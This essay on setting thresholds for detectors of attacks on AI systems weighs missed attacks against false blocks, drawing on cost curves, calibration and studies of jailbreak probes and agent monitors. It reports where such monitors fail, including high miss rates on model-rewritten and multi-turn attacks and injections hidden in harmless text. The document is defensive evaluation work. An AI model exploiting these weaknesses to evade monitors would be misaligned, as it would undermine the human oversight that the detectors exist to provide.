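Kramár and colleagues explain the weights partly by saying that "true negatives are very rare" (they must mean true positives) and partly by their wish almost never to flag ordinary traffic. So they had the base rate in mind. But because it is built into the weights, a change in the attack rate also changes the implied costs, which is easy to miss. If attacks became ten times rarer and the team kept the same weights, it would be treating each missed attack as ten times as costly as before.

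The weight of 2 for hard negatives is also easy to misread. Kramár and colleagues say that flagging one occasionally is acceptable, which suggests that they consider such a block fairly cheap. Whether the weight implies this depends on w, the share of benign traffic that is hard negatives:

C_block(hard negative) / C_block(ordinary) = (2/50) × (1 − w) / w

If hard negatives make up a share w = 3.8% of benign traffic, the weight makes the two kinds of false block cost the same. At the 0.5% assumed earlier for the invented service, blocking a hard negative would cost about eight times as much as blocking an ordinary request. It would cost less only if w were above 3.8%.

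This weight had no effect on the thresholds because the threshold-setting set contained no hard negatives. It affected only the overall score on the test set. A team that wants to protect security researchers from false blocks has to weight their requests and also include them in the data it uses to set the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues raised the weight for misses from 1 to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. They report the results with the earlier weight in an appendix. The table shows the probe they selected for further experiments.

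| Test data | Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False positives | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False positives | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Hard negatives, short prompts | False positives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | False positives | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 9.96% | 3.03% |
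| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | Misses | 69.61% | 42.46% |

With the higher weight, the probe missed fewer attacks of every kind and flagged more benign items of every kind. Security-related conversations had the largest increase in false positives, from 1.64% to 11.48%. Those percentages are consistent with an increase from 1 to 7 false positives among 61 conversations, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the two columns may come from different versions of the probe.

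The error rates for short prompts allow a rough check on the cost ratios that the two sets of weights imply at this base rate, which are 200 and 1,000. If the invented service had these error rates, raising the weight from 1 to 5 would stop about 8 more attacks a day and add about 4,900 false blocks, or roughly 600 for each additional attack stopped. A team should therefore accept that trade if its cost ratio is 1,000, but not if it is 200.

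The weights also changed which detector ranked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier with a written prompt, had the lowest overall test error when misses had a weight of 5, but came eighth when they had a weight of 1. The team could adjust the probes' thresholds to the new weights, but Gemini answers only yes or no, so its error rates stayed the same. With the weight of 1, the third-best detector was a probe that missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts. Its low FPR made up for that in the overall score, which averages the five kinds of attack before weighting them.

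Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues used another rule to score probe designs in an automated search for better ones. Each design's score was the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 4 for misses. This rule doesn't correspond to any cost ratio, because reducing any error rate other than the one with the largest weighted value would save money but leave the score unchanged.

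Raising a weight after seeing too many misses is a reasonable way for a team to find out what it cares about, and Kramár and colleagues disclose that they did this once. They don't say whether they saw those misses on the threshold-setting data or the test data. If it was the test data, the reported errors are probably slightly too low, for the same reason they would be if a team picked the best of several detectors on its test set.

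## Finding the threshold with the lowest expected cost

An item is an attack with probability π, and the system misses an attack with probability 1 − TPR, at a cost of C_miss. An item is benign with probability 1 − π, and the system blocks a benign item with probability FPR, at a cost of C_block. The average cost per item is the sum of the two:

expected cost = π × C_miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × C_block × FPR

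The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions because C_miss already has the cost of catching an attack subtracted from it. Multiplying the result by the number of items per day gives the daily cost. The tester calculates this cost at every threshold in the sweep and chooses the threshold where it is lowest.

For the invented service, suppose C_block is 1 and C_miss is 1,000, the same ratio as in the payments example. The last column repeats the calculation with a C_miss of 100.

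| Policy | Attacks missed | False blocks | Daily cost, C_miss = 1,000 | Daily cost, C_miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A | 60 | 100 | 60,100 | 6,100 |
| B | 30 | 1,000 | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 10 | 9,999 | 19,999 | 10,999 |
| D | 3 | 49,995 | 52,995 | 50,295 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

With C_miss at 1,000, point C is the cheapest, at about a fifth of the cost of having no detector. Its precision is below 1%, but the 9,999 false blocks prevent attacks that would have cost 90,000. Moving on to D would add another 39,996 false blocks to stop seven attacks worth 7,000. (Missed attacks and false blocks cost almost the same at C, but that is a coincidence. The cheapest threshold need not balance them.)

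With C_miss at 100, B has the lowest expected cost, and C costs more than having no detector. C's false blocks still cost 9,999, but stopping attacks now saves only 9,000. So a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign requests can be worse than no detector.

The expected cost calculation needs to include the base rate. Provost and Fawcett also give a shorter formula, FPR × C_block + (1 − TPR) × C_miss, which treats attacks and benign items as equally common. They say that most published work on cost-sensitive classification ranked classifiers with a similar formula. On the invented service with C_miss at 1,000, the shorter formula gives a cost of about 30 for D and 1 for blocking everything, so a team that relied on it would block every request.

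### Equal-cost lines on the ROC plot

Two operating points have the same expected cost when the extra attacks caught at one exactly pay for its extra false blocks. Setting their costs equal and rearranging gives

(TPR₂ − TPR₁) / (FPR₂ − FPR₁) = (1 − π) × C_block / (π × C_miss)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the two points, so all operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope, m. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, there are five negatives for each positive, so m is 5 if both errors cost the same. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, m is 1/5, and the best point is much further up the curve. For the invented service, m is about 10 when C_miss is 1,000 and about 100 when C_miss is 100.

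Lines further up and to the left have lower costs. If we slide a line with slope m down from the top-left corner of the plot, the first operating point it touches is the cheapest, and it must lie on the convex hull. It helps to rewrite the expected cost as

expected cost = π × C_miss × [1 − (TPR − m × FPR)]

Here π × C_miss is the cost per item of having no detector, and TPR − m × FPR is the share of that cost the detector saves. On the plot, this share is the height at which the line of slope m through the operating point meets the vertical axis. With C_miss at 1,000, the share is 0.40 at A, 0.69 at B, 0.80 at C and 0.47 at D. With C_miss at 100, it is 0.60 at B and −0.10 at C.

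The tester can also start from the strictest threshold and keep loosening it while the next band of scores has a slope above m. The slopes of the detector's five bands are 4,000, 333, 22, 1.75 and 0.03, so this method chooses threshold C if m is 10 and threshold B if m is 100. It can stop too early if a later band has a steeper slope than an earlier one, so it is safer to calculate the cost at every threshold. The tester should then measure the cost of the chosen threshold again on the test set.

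### A cut-off for calibrated scores

A calibrated score equals the probability, p, that the item is an attack. Letting such an item through costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule that includes the costs of correct decisions. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%, so the service should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. At a ratio of 100, the cut-off is about 1%.

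This rule picks the same thresholds as the equal-cost line. Of the requests between C and B, 0.22% are attacks, which is above the first cut-off and below the second. Of those between D and C, only 0.017% are attacks, which is below both. So the service should run at C in the first case and B in the second.

Calibrated scores are especially useful when the cost varies from item to item. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card transaction of x dollars. Approving a fraud loses x, and approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse the transaction when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). That is about 15% for a $100 transaction and 2% for a $10,000 one. A filter on an AI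 agent could likewise have a lower threshold for a large payment than for a small one.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whoever the applicant was. The 1 is the profit from a good loan, which belongs in the row for approvals. In this case the mistake doesn't affect the cut-off, which is 1/6 either way, but it distorts total costs and could mislead a team that compares them from month to month.

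A score is calibrated for a particular base rate. If attacks were a share b of the data used for calibration, the tester can correct the score by working with odds:

odds on the service = odds from the score × [π / (1 − π)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Elkan proved an equivalent formula for probabilities. Suppose half of the calibration data were attacks. A score of 0.90 then means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1 on that data. On the invented service, the odds are 9/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. This is just below the cut-off of 0.1%, so the service should let the request through and block only scores of at least 0.91. But if the calibration data had ten benign items for each attack, a score of 0.90 would mean a probability of about 0.9% on the service, and the service should block the request.

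The same correction applies to a default threshold of 0.5. If the scores are calibrated on a set that is half attacks, an item on the service that scores 0.5 has a 0.01% probability of being an attack. Blocking it makes sense only if a missed attack costs at least 9,999 times as much as a false block.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that attacks and benign items each look the same as before. It also assumes true probabilities, which many detectors estimate poorly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) says that developers rarely measure whether prompt-injection detectors are calibrated. It finds that real attacks can score close to zero, and correcting for the base rate won't fix those scores. The detectors it tests react more to harmful-sounding content than to the structure of an injection, so an injection inside harmless text can look safe.

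Elkan discusses a milder problem with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Its probabilities are usually too extreme, even when it ranks items well. He suggests choosing the threshold for such scores empirically, as the sweep does. He also derives a way to retrain a classifier so that 0.5 becomes the right threshold. At a cost ratio of 1,000, this means giving each benign training example a thousandth of its original weight. But he argues that reweighting has little effect on the standard methods he examines, and recommends training on the data as they are. The sweep is the better choice for a detector whose calibration is doubtful, because it depends only on how the detector ranks items.

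### Blocking nothing and blocking everything

Every cost comparison should include the first and last rows of the cost table, which need no detector and are the two ends of the ROC curve. Blocking nothing costs π × C_miss per item, and blocking everything costs (1 − π) × C_block. On the invented service, blocking nothing costs less as long as the cost ratio is below 9,999. A detector is worth using only if it saves more than it costs to run, compared with the less costly of these two options.

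*ConfGuard* (2026) makes this comparison in dollars for a monitor of language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. Under one combined attack, the monitored system cost $55 per decision, compared with $1,065 for an undefended one. With no attack, the monitored system cost $6.90 per decision, mostly for passing cases to a person. If the monitor adds that whole $6.90, it saves money only when the attack affects more than about 0.7% of decisions, so it would lose money at one attack in 10,000 decisions.

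Another of its results shows how easily leaving out a cost can make doing nothing look better than it is. Under a different attack, the undefended agent appeared to cost nothing. It was ignoring the predictions of machine failure, and the cost model didn't charge for the inspections it ordered.

A detector removes a smaller share of the expected cost as attacks become rarer. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005), calculated this share relative to the cost of the better trivial policy. They assumed that both classes had normally distributed scores and that the detector always used the best possible threshold. When the two errors cost the same, a detector with a 10% error rate on balanced classes removes 80% of the cost on those classes, half at an imbalance of about 10 to 1, and only a quarter at about 50 to 1. Extending the calculation to 9,999 to 1 gives about 0.5%.

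Other assumptions made the results worse. When the scores followed a distribution with heavier tails, the best possible detector with a 20% error rate on balanced classes saved nothing at 8 to 1. A simple practical method started with an 80% saving, which fell to 10% at 50 to 1, and beyond 100 to 1 the method did worse than the trivial policy. Better learning algorithms can't fix this if the two classes overlap.

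A detector can still reduce expected cost when attacks make up one request in 10,000, because the imbalance in Drummond and Holte's calculation includes the costs. It is the ratio of (1 − π) × C_block to π × C_miss, which is the slope m. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented service has an imbalance of 10 to 1. At that imbalance, its detector saves 80%, more than Drummond and Holte's does, because its two classes overlap less. The saving falls to 60% at a cost ratio of 100 and 30% at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 1, none of the four thresholds saves anything.

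Drummond and Holte conclude in *Learning to Live with False Alarms* that if events are rare and cost little, "we should just wait for the event to occur", but if they are rare and costly, users have to put up with many false alarms. The second case occurs at point C.

They also consider the objection that a small percentage saving may be worth having when the total cost is large. They reply that the effort of making the saving must be in proportion to the total. This is not very convincing for software. If C_block is $0.50 and C_miss is $500, the service loses $50,000 a day without a detector. A detector that removed only 2% of that loss would save $1,000 a day and would be worth running if it cost less than that.

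They suggest predicting something larger and less rare, such as a failure anywhere on a train car instead of a failure of one wheel. This works when the events are spread out. If a handful of accounts send all the attacks, as in the earlier example, scoring accounts instead of requests makes attacks even rarer. A team might still want to score accounts because it can combine the evidence from several requests.

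### A decision tree for intrusion alarms

The expected-cost formula takes for granted that someone acts on every flag and on nothing else. Ulvila and Gaffney treat this as a decision in its own right. In their decision tree, the detector first raises an alarm or stays silent. The administrator then responds or does not, and finally it turns out whether there was an intrusion. The analyst works backwards from the costs at the ends of the branches, averaging wherever chance determines the branch and taking the cheaper option wherever the administrator does. If R is the cost ratio, the result in units of C_block is

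expected cost = min{R × π × (1 − TPR), (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)} + min{R × π × TPR, (1 − π) × FPR}

The first pair of terms is for items without an alarm. The administrator can let them pass and miss any attacks among them, or respond to all of them and disrupt the benign ones. The second pair is for items with an alarm, which the administrator can ignore or respond to. If the administrator always follows the detector, the first term of the first pair and the second term of the second pair apply, and their sum is the ordinary formula.

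At point C with a cost ratio of 100, ignoring the alarms costs 9,000 a day and responding to them costs 9,999. Ignoring every alarm is cheaper and brings the total to 10,000, the same as with no detector. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) also notes that the method can support decisions that contradict the detector's report.

Ulvila and Gaffney apply the tree to figures from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, which simulated traffic at an Air Force base. There were 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions in a day, a base rate of about 6.5 in 100,000. They assume a cost ratio of 500 and use a ROC curve with five operating points, similar to one evaluated detector's curve. The daily figures in the table follow from the formula.

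| FPR | TPR | Intrusions missed | False alarms | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 43 | 0 | 21,500 |
| 0.002% | 60% | 17.2 | 13 | 8,600 |
| 0.005% | 66% | 14.6 | 33 | 7,300 |
| 0.007% | 68% | 13.8 | 46 | 6,900 |
| 0.010% | 70% | 12.9 | 66 | 6,500 |
| 0.015% | 72% | 12.0 | 99 | 6,100 |

The last point, which is the loosest threshold on the curve, has the lowest expected cost at 0.009 per session, about 72% less than with no detector. The last step of the curve has a slope of 400, well above the equal-cost slope of about 31 here, so a looser threshold would probably have reduced the expected cost further, but the curve has no data for one. When the minimum is at the end of the measured range, it is worth extending the range.

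The tree also shows when this detector stops being useful. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions are intrusions, the administrator should ignore all its alarms. If more than 0.71% are, treating every session as an intrusion has a lower expected cost than using the detector. Both limits apply only to this curve at a cost ratio of 500.

### False-positive budgets and recall floors

Many teams choose a threshold without calculating an expected cost. They may set a false-positive budget, which is an upper limit on the FPR, and take the threshold with the highest recall within it. Or they may set a recall floor and take the threshold with the lowest FPR that reaches it. Both are versions of the Neyman-Pearson rule. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) presents three ways to define the best classifier: this rule, minimising total errors, and minimising expected cost.

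Azov and colleagues capped the FPR at 0.1%, while Abbasi and colleagues aimed for at least 80% recall. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to quick detectors or to a slower language-model judge, and lets its operator set either kind of limit. The operator can choose a maximum delay and use the safest setting within it, or choose a minimum share of attacks to block and use the fastest setting that achieves it.

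Tian and Feng (2021) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that these rules are popular partly because they don't require anyone to state a cost. They don't require a base rate either. But each choice of limit still implies a range of cost ratios. Moving from B to C on the invented service adds 8,999 false blocks and catches 20 more attacks, or about 450 false blocks for each extra attack caught. If a team that stops at B is acting consistently, it must think a missed attack costs less than about 450 false blocks. The same calculation for each step gives the following ranges.

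| Rule | Resulting policy | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FPR at most 0.01%, or recall at least 40% | A | 2.5 to 30 |
| FPR at most 0.1%, or recall at least 70% | B | 30 to 450 |
| FPR at most 1%, or recall at least 90% | C | 450 to 5,700 |
| FPR at most 5%, or recall at least 95% | D | 5,700 to 317,000 |
| Recall at least 99% | Block everything | Above 317,000 |

The ranges are wide because there are only four thresholds. On a smooth curve, the implied cost ratio is a single number, (1 − π) / (π × slope), where slope is the curve's slope at the chosen threshold. Tian and Feng use this connection, called duality, to turn each limit into an extra weight on one kind of error. They find the weight that makes the limit hold, then solve an ordinary cost-weighted problem.

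The same FPR limit can imply very different cost ratios on different services. When one request in 10,000 is an attack, a limit of 0.1% implies that a missed attack costs 30 to 450 times as much as a false positive. If one in 100 were an attack, the same limit and detector would imply a ratio of 0.3 to 4.5. A team that copies another service's limit also adopts its judgement about costs, but unintentionally changes the ratio if the base rates differ.

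A recall floor can also lead to a poor choice when the detector improves. Suppose a new version can catch 99% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, or 95% at 0.5%. With a floor of 95%, the team would choose the second option, letting through four more attacks a day to avoid 5,000 false blocks. That choice is right only if the team's cost ratio is below about 1,250, and the team may have set the floor when it believed the ratio was far higher.

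### Harm that nobody wants to price

The strongest reason for using a limit is that some harms are hard to price. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, makes this argument for medical tests. A false result can cause anxiety or pain, which nobody can price precisely, so doctors require a certain accuracy for one class of patients and then do as well as possible for the other. The argument seems even stronger for a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, because any dollar figure for thousands of deaths looks arbitrary and would offend many people.

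Suppose a company refuses to assign a cost to this harm and instead requires a recall of at least 95%, so it runs the invented detector at D. Moving from C to D adds about 5,700 false blocks for each additional attack stopped. Blocking every request would stop the last three attacks, but would add about 317,000 false blocks for each one. By choosing D, the company has implicitly set the cost of a missed attack between that of about 5,700 and about 317,000 false blocks. If it considered the cost infinite, it would have to block every request.

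So the floor still requires a judgment about the cost ratio, but not a precise one. D is the best of the four thresholds for every ratio between 5,700 and 317,000, and people who would never agree on a number may well agree on that range. Choosing by expected cost has the same advantage, because the company only needs to know whether the ratio falls within the range.

The probability of disaster may be a bigger problem than its cost. Ulvila and Gaffney are willing to include the launch of a missile or the shutdown of a power grid in the cost of a missed intrusion. Suppose a disaster would do $10 billion of harm and one missed attempt in a million leads to one. The expected loss per missed attempt is then $10,000. If a false block costs $0.50, the ratio of the two costs is 20,000 and D is the right choice. If one missed attempt in 10,000 leads to disaster, the ratio is 2 million, and no threshold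 on this detector is good enough. The company should remove the dangerous capability or find a better detector. A 95% floor would have kept the company at D in both cases.

### When a limit is the better choice

A limit makes sense when the cost of false blocks rises sharply at some point. If reviewers can check 200 flags a day, any further flag goes unread or displaces another one. The expected-cost formula assigns the same cost to every false block, so it doesn't account for this rise. The cost of delay can also rise sharply if a slow response makes the product unusable.

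Limits can also protect small groups, such as the chemists whose false blocks hardly affect the average. A company can cap the FPR for chemistry questions and minimise expected cost within that cap. It could instead raise the cost assigned to blocking a chemist until the results look fair, but a cap is a more honest way to express the company's goal.

A false-positive budget is also a reasonable temporary rule for a new service that doesn't know its attack rate and has very few examples of attacks. Outsiders can check whether the service stays within the budget, even if they disagree with the team about costs.

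Meeting a limit on test data doesn't guarantee meeting it in use. Huang notes that even if a learned classifier approaches the best possible one as the data grow, it can't guarantee the required accuracy with a finite sample. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to catch 95% of cases in the training data caught fewer than that in new data on average. Huang's mathematical analysis attributes this shortfall to the tuning, which favours classifiers that happen to do well on the training data. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues set for 80% recall reached only 68% on test sessions. The best version of Azov and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 0.5% on test texts, five times their limit, though they describe the limit as a way to select settings, not a guarantee.

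A team can allow for chance by aiming for a measured FPR below its limit. Suppose it has 10,000 independent benign items and wants an FPR of at most 0.1%. If it picks a threshold that flags ten of them, the true FPR has a 58% chance of being above 0.1%. The chance is 7% with five false positives and 3% with four, so the team should allow at most four to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Tian and Feng cite a method by Tong and colleagues that does this for any detector that outputs a score. The method protects only against chance, so the FPR can still exceed the limit on traffic that differs from the test set.

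A team with good reasons for a limit should still calculate the expected costs with and without it. If the invented service caps its FPR at 0.1%, it has to run at B. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the expected cost is then equivalent to 31,000 false blocks a day instead of 20,000, so the cap is worth having only if its other benefits are worth at least 11,000 false blocks a day.

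## When the attack rate or the costs are uncertain, or attackers react

A team can measure a detector's TPR and FPR, but it usually has to guess the attack rate and the costs. These guesses affect the choice of threshold only through a single number, which we can call L:

L = π × C_miss / [(1 − π) × C_block]

L is the cost of blocking nothing divided by the cost of blocking everything, or 1/m, where m is the slope of the equal-cost lines. Dividing the expected cost by (1 − π) × C_block leaves L × (1 − TPR) + FPR. This divides every threshold's cost by the same amount, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost stays the same. A tenfold increase in the attack rate therefore has practically the same effect on the choice of threshold as a tenfold increase in the cost of each missed attack.

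The previous section gave the range of cost ratios over which each choice has the lowest expected cost at the invented service's attack rate of 1 in 10,000. The table adds the matching values of L and the ranges at two other attack rates.

| Cheapest choice | L | Cost ratio, 1 attack in 1,000 | Cost ratio, 1 in 10,000 | Cost ratio, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | below 0.00025 | below 0.25 | below 2.5 | below 25 |
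| A | 0.00025 to 0.003 | 0.25 to 3 | 2.5 to 30 | 25 to 300 |
| B | 0.003 to 0.045 | 3 to 45 | 30 to 450 | 300 to 4,500 |
| C | 0.045 to 0.57 | 45 to 570 | 450 to 5,700 | 4,500 to 57,000 |
| D | 0.57 to 32 | 570 to 32,000 | 5,700 to 317,000 | 57,000 to 3.2 million |
| Block everything | above 32 | above 32,000 | above 317,000 | above 3.2 million |

### When an order of magnitude is enough

The ranges for A, B, C and D each span a factor of at least 12. A team that puts the cost ratio at 1,000 would still be right to choose C if the true ratio were 500 or 5,000. Near a boundary the choice is less certain, but it matters less because the two neighbouring thresholds cost almost the same there. A detector with many more thresholds has narrower ranges, but a small error then only moves the choice to a threshold with nearly the same cost.

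Errors in the attack rate and in the cost ratio multiply. Suppose a team's best guesses are an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. L could then be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.9, but the two guesses are unlikely to both be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4.7, which puts L between 0.02 and 0.47. C has the lowest expected cost over most of that range, and B has the lowest at the bottom of it.

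If a team is willing to say how likely each value is, it can average over them. Expected cost rises in proportion to π × C_miss, so the team should use the arithmetic mean of that product, weighted by those likelihoods. For the person who accepted 100 false blocks to stop one attack but refused 10,000, the mean ratio is about 2,150 if every ratio in between is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. That is more than twice the geometric mean of 1,000, because high ratios add more to the expected cost than low ones take away. Both figures lead to C here, but near a boundary the team should use the arithmetic mean.

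The boundaries are also uncertain because they come from test data. With 52 attacks in the test set, about four would score between D and C. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of attacks in that range is 3% to 18%, so the boundary between C and D could be at any cost ratio from about 2,200 to 13,000. A team with so few test attacks gains little by refining its cost estimates.

### Cost curves

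Drummond and Holte designed cost curves to show how each threshold performs under every combination of attack rate and costs. The horizontal axis is

x = π × C_miss / [π × C_miss + (1 − π) × C_block]

which equals L / (1 + L) and runs from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every item wrong. It works out as

normalised cost = x × (1 − TPR) + (1 − x) × FPR

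Each operating point therefore plots as a straight line from its FPR at the left edge to its miss rate at the right edge. The line for C runs from 0.01 to 0.10, and the line for D from 0.05 to 0.03. Blocking nothing gives the diagonal from 0 to 1, and blocking everything gives the diagonal from 1 to 0.

The lowest line at each x shows the choice with the lowest expected cost. Together, these lowest pieces form the lower envelope, which contains the same information as the convex hull of the ROC curve. Each point on the hull corresponds to a piece of the envelope, and each segment of the hull corresponds to a corner where the best choice changes. For the invented detector, the corners are at x = 0.00025, 0.003, 0.043, 0.36 and 0.97. A position on an axis is much easier to read than a slope, which Drummond and Holte consider perhaps the main advantage of their plot.

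The vertical gap between a threshold's line and the envelope is its regret, the extra cost of using that threshold instead of the best one available. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented service is at x = 0.091. The line for B is at a height of 0.028 there and the line for C at 0.018. Multiplying the gap by the cost of getting every item wrong, about 1.1 million false blocks a day, gives a regret of 11,000 false blocks. (The curve alone can't give this figure, because normalising removes the absolute costs.)

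In the payments example, the cost ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 8,000. The next table gives the daily regret of each threshold, in false blocks.

| Threshold | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 | Ratio 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 40,101 | 406,105 |
| B | 0 | 11,001 | 167,005 |
| C | 6,999 | 0 | 16,004 |
| D | 46,295 | 32,996 | 0 |

No threshold is best across the whole range, but C is never more than about 16,000 false blocks a day worse than the best one. A threshold's regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best one, is always greatest at one end of the range, so checking the two ends is enough. C is therefore a reasonable choice even for a team that has no idea where in the range it is.

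Cost curves also make it hard to overlook the option of having no detector. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, the cost curve shows that a set of classifiers is useful for x between 0.14 and 0.85, while a rough reading of the ROC plot suggests 0.05 to 0.94. They also approximately repeated another researcher's published comparison of classifiers at cost ratios of up to 10. In their version, none of the classifiers did better at ratios of 5 and 10 than putting every item in the same class.

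In another example, Drummond and Holte set the threshold of a naive Bayes classifier directly from x on a dataset of sonar signals, as a team might if it mistook the classifier's scores for calibrated probabilities. The classifier did considerably worse than the trivial policies when x was below 0.2 or above 0.7. Choosing the threshold with the lowest measured cost worked much better. However, the lower envelope shows the cost of thresholds chosen on test data, so that cost needs checking on fresh data.

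A logarithmic axis is useful when attacks are rare, although they say it is unnecessary because x always lies between 0 and 1. On a linear axis 100 mm long, the ranges where using no detector, using A or using B has the lowest expected cost would share the first 4.3 mm, while D would take up about 60 mm. Plotting the cost against L on a logarithmic axis gives each range enough room, although the straight lines become curves.

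### Net benefit in medicine and the cost function in speaker recognition

Doctors have a similar plot. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed it for judging tests and prediction models by their consequences for patients. It shows the net benefit, which in the terms used here is

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × (C_block / C_miss)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person tested. On the invented service at a cost ratio of 1,000, point C catches 90 attacks a day and makes 9,999 false blocks, which are as bad as missing ten attacks. Its net benefit is therefore 80 attacks a day, the same as that of a detector that catches 80 and blocks no one wrongly.

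The horizontal axis is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold probability is 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The interview question about false blocks uses the same reasoning.

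In their made-up study, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a simple test finds 40% of those cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. At the doctor's threshold, the test has a net benefit of 3 cancers per 100 men, compared with zero for biopsying everyone. Below a threshold of about 7%, biopsying everyone is better than using the test. Vickers and colleagues draw the curve only up to 20%, because they think no reasonable doctor or patient would insist on a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. A security team could likewise limit its plot to the cost ratios that someone would defend.

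Net-benefit curves hold the base rate fixed and vary only the relative costs. They therefore suit a disease with a known prevalence better than attacks, for which the analyst must redraw the plot for each plausible rate. For a prediction model, the method also uses the threshold probability as the cut-off for the model's score, so poor calibration lowers the net benefit. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predicted risks are all ten times too low, so that a man with a 40% risk gets a prediction of 4%.

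Vickers and colleagues also argue that statistical significance should have little influence on which option to choose. For example, if one bus route has averaged 30 minutes and another 35, a traveler should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant. Drummond and Holte, by contrast, give a way to test whether two classifiers differ significantly at each x. For two thresholds of the same detector, Vickers and colleagues have the better argument, because changing a threshold takes almost no effort. The uncertainty still helps in deciding whether to collect more examples of attacks before choosing.

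In speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, evaluators fix the costs and the base rate in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluates such systems, and in 1999 it was already scoring them with a detection cost function, the expected-cost formula with the target speaker in place of the attack. NIST (2016) set both costs to 1 and the share of targets to 1% in one setting and 0.5% in another. In 2018, it kept those settings for telephone speech and set the share of targets to 5% for sound taken from videos.

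With equal costs, a target share of 1% gives an L of 0.0101. The invented service has the same L at a cost ratio of 101, so a detector tuned for either would use threshold B. The 5% setting corresponds to a cost ratio of about 530 and would lead to threshold C. Fixing L makes a contest's entrants comparable, but their ranking may not hold for a service with a very different L.

NIST divides the cost by the lowest cost a system could achieve without looking at the data. When L is below 1, that lowest cost comes from blocking nothing, so a detector that scores above 1 is worse than no detector. The table compares the measures on the invented service at a cost ratio of 1,000.

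| Policy | Daily cost in false blocks | Drummond and Holte's normalised cost | NIST's normalised cost | Net benefit, attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 100,000 | 0.091 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A | 60,100 | 0.055 | 0.60 | 40 |
| B | 31,000 | 0.028 | 0.31 | 69 |
| C | 19,999 | 0.018 | 0.20 | 80 |
| D | 52,995 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 47 |

The policies rank in the same order in all four columns. NIST's version is probably the easiest to explain to a manager, because a value of 0.20 means the service still incurs 20% of the cost it would have with no detector.

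### Estimating the attack rate from the flag rate

A service always knows what share of its traffic it flags. This flag rate equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At point B, the service flags 1,070 requests in a million, a rate of 0.00107. Subtracting the FPR of 0.001 and dividing by 0.699 gives 0.0001, the correct attack rate. The method is attractive because it doesn't require labeling live traffic.

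When attacks are rare, the subtraction removes nearly all the flagged requests, so a small error in the FPR causes a large error in the estimate. Suppose the true FPR is 0.0011 and the team believes it is 0.001. The service then flags 1,170 requests, and the formula gives 243 attacks instead of 100. If the true FPR is 0.0009, the estimate is negative. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 380,000 labelled benign items, and estimating the attack rate to within 20% would take nearly 20 million. Even then, benign traffic changes from month to month, and a new kind of harmless request could look like a wave of attacks.

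Stricter thresholds give better estimates of the number of attacks. If the true FPR is 10% higher than the team believes, the estimate is 25% too high at threshold A but about 12 times too high at C. Having someone review the flags is better still, because the estimate then doesn't depend on the FPR. At A, a reviewer would find 40 real attacks among 140 flags, and dividing 40 by the TPR of 0.40 gives an estimate of 100 attacks.

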